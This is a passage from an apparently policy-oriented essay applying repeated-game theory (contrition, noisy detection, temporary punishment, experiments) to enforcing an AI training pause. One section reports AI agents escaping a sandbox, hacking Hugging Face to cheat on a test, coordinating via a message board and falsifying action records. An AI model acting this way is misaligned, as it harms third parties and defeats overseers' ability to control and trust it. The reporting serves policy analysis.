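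Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, give some evidence that contrite tit-for-tat often takes over a population. They started 100 simulated populations with only constant defectors, added random new rules over time, and made 0.1% of moves go wrong. In one version, with a high temptation to defect, 79 of the 100 populations ended up playing contrite tit-for-tat or something close to it.

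### Wu and Axelrod's noisy tournament

The best-known test of contrition is in Wu and Axelrod (1995), *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, which Axelrod reprinted in *The Complexity of Cooperation*. They tested four new rules against the 63 programs from Axelrod's second tournament, with a 1% chance that each move would be the opposite of what the player intended. Games averaged 151 moves, and they repeated the whole tournament twenty times to get stable averages. The generous rules cooperated 10% of the time when they would otherwise have defected.

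| Rule | Rank against the 63 original programs | Fate over 2,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Generous tit-for-tat | Above all 63 | Early success, then faded |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Above all but five | 97% of the population |
| Generous win-stay-lose-shift | Below 48 | Under one in a million by generation 100 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Below 55 | Under one in a million by generation 100 |

The last column comes from an ecological simulation. All 67 rules started with equal shares, and each rule's share in the next generation depended on its score in the previous one. One of the original programs did well for a few hundred generations and then declined as the weaker programs disappeared. Contrite tit-for-tat was in the lead by generation 1,000.

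Wu and Axelrod also varied the noise level from 0.1% to 10%. Generous and contrite tit-for-tat both did well throughout, though the generous version did slightly better at low noise and the contrite version did slightly better above 1%.

Contrition did better in the simulation than in the tournament because a contrite player can correct only its own mistakes. If its partner plays plain tit-for-tat and defects by accident, the contrite player retaliates, and the two keep retaliating in turn. The 63 original programs were written for a game without noise, and many could not correct their own errors. Once such programs had died out in the simulation, each player needed only to correct its own mistakes. This suggests that two states should adopt contrition together, by writing it into the agreement. A state that adopted it alone would still need some generosity to handle its partner's accidents.

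All the noise in this tournament was implementation error. A player knew when its own move had gone wrong, and its partner saw the move correctly.

### When the accused did nothing wrong

Suppose both governments follow the contrite rule and keep the pause, but A's detector gives a false alarm in period 1. Each side keeps its own record of who is at fault.

| Period | A | B | A's view of B afterwards | B's view of A afterwards |
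|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restrains | Restrains | Broke the pause (false) | Kept the pause |
| 2 | Races to punish B | Restrains | Has made amends | Broke the pause |
| 3 | Restrains | Races to punish A | Broke the pause | Has made amends |
| 4 | Races to punish B | Restrains | Has made amends | Broke the pause |

B restrains in period 2 because it thinks nothing has happened, and A takes this for repentance. B then sees what it takes to be an unprovoked breach by A and punishes it. A believes its action was justified, so it treats B's punishment as a new offence. Boerlijst and colleagues trace the same sequence and find that the players alternate just as they would under plain tit-for-tat. Both sides are following a rule that tells the guilty party to give way, but each believes the other is guilty.

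A shared record solves this, even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose a joint inspectorate sends the same reading to both governments, and both have agreed to treat any reading above the threshold as a breach. After a false alarm, B knows that it is officially in bad standing. It accepts one period of punishment for something it did not do, and the pause resumes. With the imaginary detector, each state would restrain about 88% of the time at the lax setting, 95% at the middle setting and 99% at the strict one. Plain tit-for-tat managed 50%, 88% and 98%, and only if states sometimes overlooked each other's retaliation. The shared record works just as well when retaliation is public. (The strict setting still narrowly fails to deter cheating, as it did before.)

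Refusing punishment gains B 0.4 now and loses it 1.9 later, the same as if it were guilty. But accepting would be much harder politically, because B's leaders would have to explain at home why they were holding back while a rival trained, as a penalty for a breach they knew had never happened.

Some rules try to avoid judging guilt. Yi and colleagues propose one in which a player who notices its own error temporarily does the opposite of the other side's last move. The player returns to tit-for-tat once both sides are cooperating again, or if the other side alone defects twice in a row. Each player is responsible only for its own mistakes, but the result assumes that both see every move correctly.

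Boerlijst and colleagues found a rule, Prudent Pavlov, that does survive misperception. It works like win-stay-lose-shift, except that after any breach both sides must race for two periods before returning to restraint. After A's false alarm, A races alone in period 2, both race in periods 3 and 4, and the pause resumes in period 5. Nobody has to decide who was at fault. A state that always raced against this rule would average 1.73, less than the 2.5 from keeping the pause. But every accident leads both sides to race for two periods, which is a lot if each period carries a real risk of catastrophe.

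### Breaches that no government ordered

In many countries companies run the large AI laboratories, so a state could break an agreement without anyone in government having decided to. Armies had the same problem in the First World War, when troops in facing trenches often kept an informal truce. In *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Axelrod quotes a British officer's story about a salvo that suddenly arrived from the German side. A soldier from the Saxon unit opposite climbed onto the parapet, apologised and blamed "that damned Prussian artillery". Standing up in front of angry enemy troops made his apology more believable than a shout from inside the trench would have been.

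A corporate incident in July 2026 shows what a breach that nobody ordered might look like with AI, although it violated no treaty. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The agents were meant to have no internet access, but they found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to look for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the episode as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

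The contrite rule assumes that an offender knows when it has offended, but OpenAI didn't know for more than a week. OpenAI's agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by July 11. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on July 19. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realised only then that the two incidents were the same, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. If someone had accused OpenAI on July 17, it could have denied everything in good faith, and a government that did so in the same position would look like a liar a few days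 later.

It may also be too generous to call the breach an accident. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet and leaving each other messages on a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. An agreement that excused every unintended breach would give governments little reason to make laboratories follow up warnings like these.

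Anthropic has reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. A restraint agreement could require the same, because a government whose laboratories keep no log may not learn of a breach until its rival complains.

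### What contrition would consist of

In the model, a side shows contrition by holding back for one period while the other side races. Real states would need to do something more specific, and OpenAI's response to the break-in included rough versions of several steps they could take.

It disclosed its role on July 21, the day after making the connection, and published a full technical report on August 26. The drawback of disclosing early is that the first account will probably be incomplete. The Record noted that OpenAI and Hugging Face at first described materially different routes into Hugging Face's systems. The companies were on good terms, so they could treat the discrepancy as a detail to sort out, but a suspicious rival might have taken it for a cover story.

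OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold after that. A pause is the closest match to the penalty in the model, since the offender loses time that its rivals can use. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the company said its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". A different model, Astra, had reached a level of hacking ability at which OpenAI's own policy called for a pause. If B would have paused anyway, A has no reason to count the pause as a penalty. A treaty would need to set the penalty beforehand and add it to whatever the offender already had planned.

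OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to provide an outside view, and three researchers spent six days on site. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's planned fixes. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report objected to the restrictions and asked for the kind of access given to the US agency that investigates air crashes.

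METR acknowledged that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing, although it stood by its conclusions. Treaty inspectors would face the same difficulty. An offender that can choose the investigators and their terms is not really submitting to judgement. If the agreement set those terms before any breach, investigators would have less need to worry about being invited back.

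Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also asked for compensation. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that he requested the records of what the agents did and $100 million worth of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build cyber defences. States could use similar compensation. If B gave A computing power, or let A use some of B's permitted allowance, A would recover more of its loss without having to resume large training runs.

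### Deliberate breaches that look like accidents

One objection is that a state could train in secret and blame an engineer when caught. Axelrod saw a small version of this at a US-Soviet conference in 1988, where two security specialists, the American Catherine Kelleher and the Soviet Sergei Blagovolin, played a noisy prisoner's dilemma in front of an audience. Each move had a one-in-six chance of going wrong, and only the player who made it would know. Kelleher defected in six of nine moves, only once by accident. Blagovolin attributed most of these defections to error because he had expected Americans, and women in particular, to be cooperative. Kelleher had guessed he would and took advantage of it.

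Axelrod calculated that Kelleher scored 25 points and Blagovolin 15. If both had played tit-for-tat with contrition, they would have scored 27 and 22. Blagovolin's mistake was to excuse defections because they might have been accidents. Under a contrite rule, the offender must accept punishment whatever its motive, so it gains nothing by falsely claiming an accident.

That defence works only if B loses at least as much from the penalty as it gained from the breach. In the running example, B gains 0.7 from a one-period breach and loses 1.9 from one period of accepted punishment, so breaching and then apologising is a losing strategy if A always notices. If the detector is imperfect, the penalty has to be heavier, as with any threat of retaliation. B must then lose about 1.2 at the middle setting and 1.9 at the strict one.

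The penalty must also leave states a reason to confess. Suppose B accidentally breaches the agreement while A's detector is at the middle setting. If B keeps quiet, there is a 64% chance that A finds out, so the expected penalty is 0.64 × 1.9, or about 1.2. If the penalty for confessing is also 1.9, B will say nothing. The penalty for confessing should therefore be below 1.2, but above 0.7 so that states don't gain by breaching on purpose and then confessing. At the strict setting, the expected penalty for silence is only about 0.7, which leaves almost no room for a penalty that encourages confession without also encouraging deliberate breaches.

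An agreement could instead try to establish whether a breach was intended, but B would presumably offer its own records as proof of an accident, and those records could be false. In the OpenAI case, the agents looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Knowing B's motive would also be of limited use to A, because a model that B trained by accident is as useful to B as one it trained on purpose.

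The calculations so far assume that the gain from a breach ends when the breach does. OpenAI's agents gained nothing, since the break-in did not improve their test scores. But a forbidden training run would leave B with a trained model. If that model were worth 0.7 to B in every period from then on, the total gain would be 7 with δ = 0.9, and one period of punishment would be far too little to offset it.

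| Detection | Periods of punishment needed to deter a lasting gain of 0.7 |
|---|---|
| Certain | 5 |
| Middle setting | 12 |
| Strict setting | More than the 14 that B would accept |

These figures are rough because they ignore false alarms in later periods. They leave little room between a penalty that deters and one that the offender would refuse. If the model were worth much more than 0.7 per period, no penalty that B would accept could deter the breach at the middle setting either.

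The alternative is to take the gain away. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible and restricted researchers' access to it, according to its July statement (2026). B could do the same with a forbidden model, or delete it in front of inspectors. A would still have to trust that no copy existed, and B's engineers would remember what they had learned from training it. A could also demand permission to train an equally capable model of its own. That would remove B's advantage, but there would then be two of the systems the agreement was meant to prevent.

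## Punishing rarely and for a fixed time

A restraint agreement can also work without anyone deciding who is guilty. After an alarm, both states race for an agreed time and then return to the pause. Grim trigger is the extreme case, in which they never return.

Suppose a joint inspectorate publishes one reading each quarter for the pause as a whole. It works like the imaginary detector, except that a violation by either state raises the average reading. If neither state cheats, grim trigger keeps the pause going until the first false alarm, which takes 1/a quarters on average, or about 6 quarters at the lax setting, 20 at the middle one and 100 at the strict one. Many pauses would end much sooner than the average. Even without cheating, the chance of collapse within ten years is 87% at the middle setting and 33% at the strict one. If the inspectorate published separate readings for A and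 B, a false alarm about either would start the race, and the pause would last about half as long.

### Price wars that end

Green and Porter avoid this outcome by having the cartel return to collusion after a fixed time. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. At the agreed output, these effects balance, so no firm gains by producing more.

Their numerical example is a cartel that receives price data every week. In any normal week there is a 2.5% chance that weak demand pushes the price below the trigger, and each price war lasts ten weeks. The firms therefore collude for an average of 40 weeks between price wars, so they have about one a year. These numbers are close to the ones Porter estimated for the American railway cartel of the 1880s. The example cartel spends a fifth of its time in price wars but continues indefinitely, whereas under grim trigger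 it would last 40 weeks on average.

Green and Porter also note that a cartel does better by aiming for less than the full monopoly profit. Its members earn less in normal times, but they also have less to gain by cheating, so the cartel needs fewer or shorter price wars. A training pause could do something similar by permitting some medium-sized runs that a stricter pause would ban.

### What false alarms cost

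The earlier condition for deterrence, (d − a)K ≥ T − R, also gives the cost of punishing innocent states. K is the total loss that one alarm brings to a state, now discounted to the present. A state that keeps the pause gets R each quarter but has a probability a of losing K, so the pause is worth R − aK per quarter. Since innocent states pay K too, it should be as small as the condition allows, which is (T − R)/(d − a). Putting that into R − aK gives the value of the best agreement that treats both states alike:

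v = R − (T − R) × a/(d − a).

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, derived an expression of this kind for partners who observe each other imperfectly. The loss also equals (T − R)/(d/a − 1), so it depends on the detector only through the likelihood ratio, d/a. In the running example, the loss per quarter is about 0.16 at the lax setting, 0.06 at the middle one and 0.02 at the strict one.

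Restraint beats permanent racing only if the likelihood ratio exceeds 1 + (T − R)/(R − P), or about 1.5. Below that, false alarms cancel the pause's gains. The earlier invented example of capability jumps had a ratio of roughly 1.5. A pause that relied on such evidence alone would be worth at most 1.1 per quarter, compared with 1.0 for racing.

We now need to find how long the race must last. The δ of 0.9 per quarter used so far describes a rather impatient government, which values a payoff a year away at two thirds of the same payoff today. Suppose instead that both governments have a monthly discount factor of 0.99, which is about 0.97 per quarter. A state then loses a little under 1.5 from one quarter of racing and a little under 3 from two.

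| Setting | Loss needed to deter (K) | Shortest sufficient race | Value of the pause with that race | Value under grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 1.0 | 1 quarter | 2.30 | 1.24 |
| Middle | 1.2 | 1 quarter | 2.43 | 1.57 |
| Strict | 1.9 | 2 quarters | 2.47 | 2.13 |

The lengths are the same with a δ of 0.9. The values are slightly lower than the formula's because the race lasts a whole number of quarters, which makes the punishment slightly larger than necessary. Under grim trigger, the punishment is far larger than necessary. At the middle setting, each state loses about 18.5 after an alarm, when a loss of 1.2 would be enough to deter cheating.

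These calculations assume that the pause has no end date. Hao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games*, studied temporary punishment in games with a deadline, where players can revise their moves at random moments but only the final moves count. In their rule, retaliation lasts for a fixed fraction of the time remaining. If the fraction were a fifth, a breach ten months before the deadline would bring two months of retaliation. In simulations, they found this rule more robust than grim trigger. A pause brings benefits throughout and not just at the end, so the result applies only loosely to it, but a treaty with an expiry date could scale its penalties in the same way.

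### Rare alarms need heavier punishment

The strict setting does best in this table. It failed to deter cheating under tit-for-tat, where the punishment lasted only one period, but it does deter cheating when the punishment lasts two. That is twice as long as the lax setting's punishment, but innocent states suffer it one sixteenth as often.

The economist David Pearce pointed out in 1992 that parties generally lose efficiency if they punish a wider range of results and soften the punishment to match, because the wider range distinguishes good behaviour from bad less well. *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) quotes the passage.

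Punishment can also become heavier without becoming longer. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, distinguished between measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement and measures that go beyond it. Resuming training only restores that situation. At the strict setting, one quarter of racing would be enough if it came with sanctions that cost each state a further 0.5 or so. (Sabotage would also go beyond restoration, but it brings dangers of its own.)

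By the same logic, the inspectorate should set the threshold higher still. At a threshold of 3, if no one cheated, there would be one false alarm every 185 years on average. Inspectors would catch only 16% of violations, so each alarm would have to trigger four quarters of racing to deter cheating, and the loss from false alarms would be less than 0.01 per quarter. At a threshold of 4, inspectors would catch about 2% of violations, the race would have to last eight and a half years, and the loss would be 0.001 per quarter. At a threshold of 5, even a permanent race would not deter cheating.

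Moving from the strict setting to a threshold of 4 therefore gains each state less than 0.03 per quarter, while the pause is worth about 2.5. That gain is small given that, with that threshold, one mistake leads to eight and a half years of racing.

### When harsh punishment backfires

Those figures also hold only if the inspectorate knows its false alarm rate. At a threshold of 4, the theoretical rate is about one in 32,000 quarters, which nobody could confirm without about 8,000 years of data from periods of compliance. Real detectors fail in ways that a bell curve does not describe, as Kimpson's power monitor did when its reference recordings left out idle time.

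If the true false alarm rate at that threshold were 1%, the two states would spend about 25% of their time racing, and the value of the pause would fall to 2.24. Underestimating the false alarm rate does much less harm under the strict setting with its two-quarter race. If the rate there were 3% instead of 1%, the value of the pause would fall only from 2.47 to 2.42.

Retaliation may also last longer than planned. Laboratories that have resumed training may lobby against stopping again, and each government may wait for the other to stop first. If each quarter of racing had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of making the race permanent, the value of the pause would fall from 2.30 to 2.07 at the lax setting and from 2.47 to 2.43 at the strict one. The drop is larger at the lax setting because races start much more often there.

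The risk of a permanent race also deters cheating. With that 5% risk, a single quarter of racing would be enough at the strict setting, instead of the two needed without it. A treaty designed without accounting for the risk would therefore set punishments twice as long as necessary.

Some evidence suggests that people find it hard to return to cooperation on schedule. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* describes an experiment that tested Green and Porter's theory along with another theory of cartels. Both theories are known for predicting temporary price wars, but permanent price wars fitted the participants' behaviour better. A treaty would have to make the end of the punishment as definite as its beginning, for instance by fixing in advance the date when inspectors return and both sides switch off their training clusters.

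Some scholars object to punishment more broadly. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, describe a "managerial school", which includes Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes. These scholars observe that states generally comply with treaties and that enforcement has had little to do with it. They attribute most breaches to ambiguous wording, limited administrative capacity or changed circumstances, and warn that answering a minor violation could set off a long series of retaliations. They would rather settle disputes by consultation and help states comply.

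Downs and colleagues reply that states choose which treaties to sign, and mostly sign ones that require little of them. They compare this to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes after its rehearsals are cut, because it has switched to easier music. In their model of a tariff agreement, as the required cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the treaty's benefits. Two periods of punishment are enough to support a 5% cut in tariffs, but even endless punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

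The training pause has a similar limit. With a quarterly δ of 0.97, grim trigger could deter cheating as long as the one-off gain was no more than about 5 at the lax setting, 11 at the middle one and 13 at the strict one. The gain of 0.7 in the running example is far below all three. But if a secret training run produced a model that stayed useful for years, the gain could easily exceed them.

Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, reports data on fifty environmental agreements that the United States had joined. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, and ten named specific sanctions, procedures for imposing them, fines or domestic enforcement. Agreements that had changed states' behaviour more tended to have stronger enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74. Downs admits that the measure of behavioural change is crude, and a correlation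 can't show that enforcement caused the change. Still, a pause on large training runs would demand far more than a typical environmental treaty, so the good record of treaties without penalties is weak evidence that a pause would work without them.

Governments may themselves prefer a moderate penalty. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world trade treaty until 1995, had notably weak enforcement, and Downs suggests that its members wanted it that way. They expected to need to protect an industry occasionally, for example in a severe recession, but could not predict exactly when. A moderate penalty discouraged routine cheating and still let them break the rules in an emergency. Allowing such exceptions is more dangerous in a training pause, since one breach might be enough to produce the system that the pause was meant to prevent.

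Escobar and Llanes (2015), in *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection*, analyse relationships in which neither side can see when the other's circumstances change, so an apparently hostile act may be a sign of such a change. In the best equilibria for very patient players, each side forgives these acts but counts them, and starts punishing once the number becomes suspiciously high. A government could likewise excuse minor breaches of a pause but record each one, and punish only when there have been suspiciously many.

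### Arms races with imprecise intelligence

Arms control theorists reached similar conclusions about noisy evidence. Under tit-for-tat, a false alarm can start a spiral of retaliation. States could reduce this risk by making the penalty milder, but Downs, summarising earlier work with the statistician David Rocke, thinks it better to make the penalty heavier and demand more evidence before imposing it. The less precise a state's intelligence, the larger the apparent excess over the treaty limit it should tolerate before acting.

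Suppose the imaginary detector's noise grew by half, from a standard deviation of 1 to 1.5. If the inspectorate kept the strict threshold of 2.33, false alarms would rise from 1% to 6% per quarter. With a two-quarter race, each state would lose about 0.15 per quarter to them. If the inspectorate raised the threshold to about 3.5, the false alarm rate would return to 1%, but inspectors would catch only 16% of violations. The race would then have to last four quarters, and each state would lose about 0.05 per quarter to false alarms. The higher threshold and longer race would therefore cut the loss by two thirds, provided that the inspectorate knows how noisy its detector has become.

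Bias is harder to deal with than noise because it doesn't average out. Downs and Rocke, in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, simulated rival states that try to slow an arms race through their actions instead of negotiation. They assumed that states perceive each other with some bias, and remarked that a larger bias would make such bargaining almost impossible, while assuming a smaller one would be "historically naive". For the imaginary detector, if suspicious analysts consistently scored a rival's behaviour one point too high, the false alarm rate at the strict threshold would rise from 1% to 9%. Repeated readings by the same analysts would not reveal the error, but an inspectorate with staff from both countries might.

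One of the simulated strategies is "cautious reciprocity", in which a state answers a cooperative gesture with a smaller one. This would suit states returning to a training pause after a race. If B shut down half its training capacity, A could shut down a quarter of its own and wait to see what B did next. A would risk less than if it stopped at once, but the return to the pause would take longer, and the detector could be wrong at every extra step.

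Leaders may find a high trigger politically difficult. A government that waits for strong evidence has to explain why it did nothing about weaker evidence, and its opponents will accuse it of ignoring violations. Downs therefore expects governments to be less tolerant than they should be, so cooperation will break down more often than necessary as politicians retaliate for violations that never happened. A treaty could partly protect leaders by stating the threshold publicly in advance. A minister could then say that the reading fell short of the agreed standard, which is easier to defend than a personal decision not to retaliate.

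### Judging the evidence less often

Abreu and colleagues showed that more frequent reviews can make cooperation harder, even though they give a state less time to cheat before anyone looks. If partners observe each other perfectly, reviewing more often has the same effect as being more patient. If they observe each other imperfectly, greater patience always helps cooperation. But when the partners are already patient, cooperation becomes harder if they can change their behaviour more often or receive the accumulated evidence sooner.

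Suppose the inspectorate splits the evidence in each quarterly reading evenly among shorter periods and adjusts the threshold to keep false alarms at the strict setting's average of one every 25 years.

| Evidence judged | Chance of catching a state that cheats for one period | Loss needed to deter (K) | Cost of false alarms per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | 37% | 1.9 | 0.02 |
| Every month | 6% | 4.1 | 0.04 |
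| Every week | 0.4% | 14 | 0.14 |
| Every day | 0.02% | 57 | Cannot deter |

A day's cheating gains very little, but it is even harder to detect against a day's noise, so the punishment must grow as the periods shrink. With daily judgements, the punishment would have to impose a loss of 57, but even a permanent race imposes a loss of only about 37. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007) proved a similar result for cartels in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*. When firms watch a continuously fluctuating price and can adjust their output very often, the gains from collusion disappear.

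Two features of AI make this less worrying. Large training runs take weeks or months, so to profit from a breach a state has to commit to it for much longer than the single day assumed in the daily row. Some evidence also comes as a distinct event, such as a whistleblower's report, rather than as a slight shift in a noisy average. If such reports were ten times as likely when a state was cheating, a report would be just as informative whether the inspectorate met weekly or yearly.

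An inspectorate can also pool its evidence deliberately. Suppose, at the lax setting, it seals each quarterly result for six months and orders a race only if both quarters gave an alarm. The average wait for a mistaken race then rises from 19 months to about 20 years. Each race must last six quarters instead of one, but the value of the pause still rises from 2.30 to 2.41 per quarter.

This resembles tit-for-two-tats, which a rival could exploit by cheating in every other period. Sealing the results prevents this. If B knew that the first quarter had raised no alarm, it could safely cheat in the second. Because it doesn't know, cheating in either quarter makes a race more likely.

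Like tit-for-two-tats, pooling works less well if one innocent cause sets off alarms in both quarters. It also delays the response to a real breach, which could be very harmful if the breach gave one side a lasting lead. The inspectorate could reduce that danger by collecting data continuously and opening the sealed results early if a reading were extreme. If the threshold for doing so were 4, for example, an honest state would almost never exceed it.

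### Making the suspected side pay the other

All these punishments are wasteful because both states race, including the one nobody suspects. Green and Porter's cartel has to punish every member because the market price shows that somebody may have overproduced but not who, and the firms have no way to punish one member separately. An inspectorate with separate readings for A and B could make punishment less wasteful.

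Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, showed that sufficiently patient players can come very close to the full value of cooperation if public evidence can distinguish one player's cheating from another's. When the evidence points to one player, the agreement shifts future benefits from that player to the others. The prospect of this loss still deters cheating, but the group as a whole loses almost nothing.

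Suppose the inspectorate uses the middle setting for each state separately, and a state whose reading raises an alarm must give the other something worth 1.2. The transfer could be money or computing power for uses that the pause permits. If both states are honest, each makes a transfer in 5% of quarters and receives one in 5%, so the transfers cancel out over time and each state averages the full 2.5. If any alarm about either state led both to race, false alarms would reduce each state's average payoff by about 0.12 per quarter.

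The penalty under contrite tit-for-tat is a partial version of this. The suspected state holds back while the other trains, and their combined payoff for the quarter is 3.8, compared with 5.0 if both restrain and 2.0 if both race. The total is 1.2 lower than under mutual restraint mainly because one state's training raises the risk of catastrophe for both. A payment that doesn't involve frontier training avoids that risk.

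With such payments, each state profits when the other is accused. A could exaggerate its intelligence about B or press the inspectors to lower B's threshold. Neither state has that incentive when an alarm leads to a quarter of racing, which hurts both. The payments therefore work only if neither government can influence the readings and the evidence identifies the right state. Evidence of an undeclared training run on rented servers in a third country would not show which state was responsible.

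## Laboratory experiments on forgiveness under noise

The calculations so far show which rules would keep a pause going if both governments followed them. To find out which rules people choose, economists have paid volunteers to play the prisoner's dilemma with errors built in. When cooperation was valuable enough, most volunteers did not retaliate after a first defection.

### Leniency and forgiveness

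For *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people at Harvard play a repeated game in anonymous pairs. In each round, a player could pay 2 points to give the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. The computer reversed each choice with a probability of one in eight. Players learned when it had reversed their own choice, but they saw only the result of their partner's choice and couldn't tell whether it had been reversed. After each round the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing, so it lasted about eight rounds on average, and then everyone got a new partner. Thirty points were worth a dollar, and people took home about $22 each.

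The errors in the experiment were implementation errors, and both players saw the same moves. The payoffs are close enough to those of the running example to be useful. In the running example, the gain from breaking out (T − R) is 47% of the advantage of mutual restraint over a race (R − P). In the experiment, it was 200%, 100%, 67% and 33% for benefits of 3, 4, 5 and 8. The experiment's error rate falls between the false alarm rates of the middle and lax settings.

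With a benefit of 3, constant defection is the only equilibrium, and people cooperated 32% of the time. With the larger benefits, cooperation can be an equilibrium, and people cooperated 49% to 61% of the time.

Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish leniency from forgiveness. A lenient player waits before punishing, and a forgiving player returns to cooperation after punishing. Tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient, while grim trigger is neither. In an AI agreement, waiting for a second alarm before retaliating would be lenient, and ending a retaliatory race on a fixed date would be forgiving.

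They also varied the error rate, keeping the benefit at 8.

| Error rate | Cooperation overall | Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation in the round after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People were much more lenient when errors were possible. Many wrote afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an accident. The researchers were surprised that people were no more lenient at the higher error rate than at the lower one. However, the differences in leniency and forgiveness between the two rates could be due to chance.

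### Which strategies people used and what they earned

A player's choices do not directly reveal the rule behind them. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore listed 20 candidate rules, some from earlier theory and some from the players' own descriptions. They assumed that each person followed one rule but occasionally slipped, and calculated which mix of rules made the recorded choices most likely. When they tested the method on simulated players whose rules they knew, it recovered the mix well. The noise in the game helped them identify the rules, because two people who cooperate in every round never show how they would respond to a defection.

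The table gives the estimated share of players using each main rule and the points that rule would earn per game against the actual mix of players.

| Rule | Share (benefit 4) | Points (benefit 4) | Share (benefit 8) | Points (benefit 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 17% | 8.5 | 23% | 21.0 |
| Grim trigger | 7% | 8.4 | 4% | 24.0 |
| Grim trigger after two bad rounds in a row | 18% | 9.0 | 5% | 27.9 |
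| Grim trigger after three bad rounds in a row | 28% | 9.0 | 11% | 29.2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 6% | 8.7 | 7% | 29.0 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 0% | 8.7 | 20% | 29.7 |
| Two punishments after two defections in a row | 11% | 8.9 | 12% | 29.6 |

When the benefit was 8, grim trigger did badly, but adding either leniency or forgiveness recovered most of the loss. A player who waited for three bad rounds and then never forgave earned 29.2, and a tit-for-tat player, who punished at once but forgave, earned 29.0. Tit-for-two-tats, which is both lenient and forgiving, earned only slightly more. When the benefit was 4, the best rules were lenient and unforgiving.

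These games probably understate the value of forgiveness. When a player gave up on a partner for good, only about seven more rounds remained on average. A government with a quarterly discount factor of 0.97 weighs the future as if about 32 more quarters remained, so it would lose much more by retaliating permanently. The short games also made it hard to tell a long punishment from a permanent one, so some players whom the researchers classed as unforgiving might have relented later.

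Leniency did not pay when the benefit was only 3. Constant defection then earned the most, 3.7 points, and tit-for-two-tats earned 1.5.

Defecting in every other round beats tit-for-two-tats. Fudenberg and colleagues included that strategy among their 20 candidates, but at most 1% of players used it in any version of the experiment. Nobody seems to have discovered the most profitable response to lenient players either, which was to defect in the first round and then play leniently. It would have earned only 0.2% more than the best cooperative rule with a benefit of 8, and about 5% more with a benefit of 4. This is mildly reassuring, but the volunteers had 90 minutes and little money at stake, whereas a government's analysts could spend months looking for such a strategy.

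Most of the players' leniency came from counting offences, and there was little sign of the random forgiveness that generous tit-for-tat prescribes. There was also no sign that anyone used win-stay-lose-shift, even with a benefit of 8, where it is an equilibrium.

With a benefit of 8, constant defection earned less than any other rule in use, yet almost a quarter of players chose it. Fudenberg and colleagues suspect that many of them never learned that other rules earned more, because they hardly ever tried cooperating. A government that refused every pause would likewise never find out whether its rival would have kept one.

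At the end of the session, each participant could give money to a stranger, and the amount they gave did not predict how lenient they had been. The researchers concluded that players had been lenient mostly for strategic reasons rather than out of kindness. This makes the result somewhat more relevant to rival governments, which have little reason to be kind to each other.

### Public and private evidence

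Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, studied perception errors instead. Their 206 participants at New York University always carried out the move they chose. One version of the game had no errors, but in the other two the signal about each move was wrong one time in ten. Both players saw both signals in the public version, while in the private version each saw only the signal about the other's move, so neither knew what the other had seen. Games had a 90% chance of continuing after each round. On average, each player earned 42.2 points if both cooperated and 19.8 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 50.2 and a lone cooperator 11.8.

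| | No errors | Public signals | Private signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation overall | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Cooperation after defecting and seeing a good signal | 22% | 47% | 35% |
| Share of players with lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |
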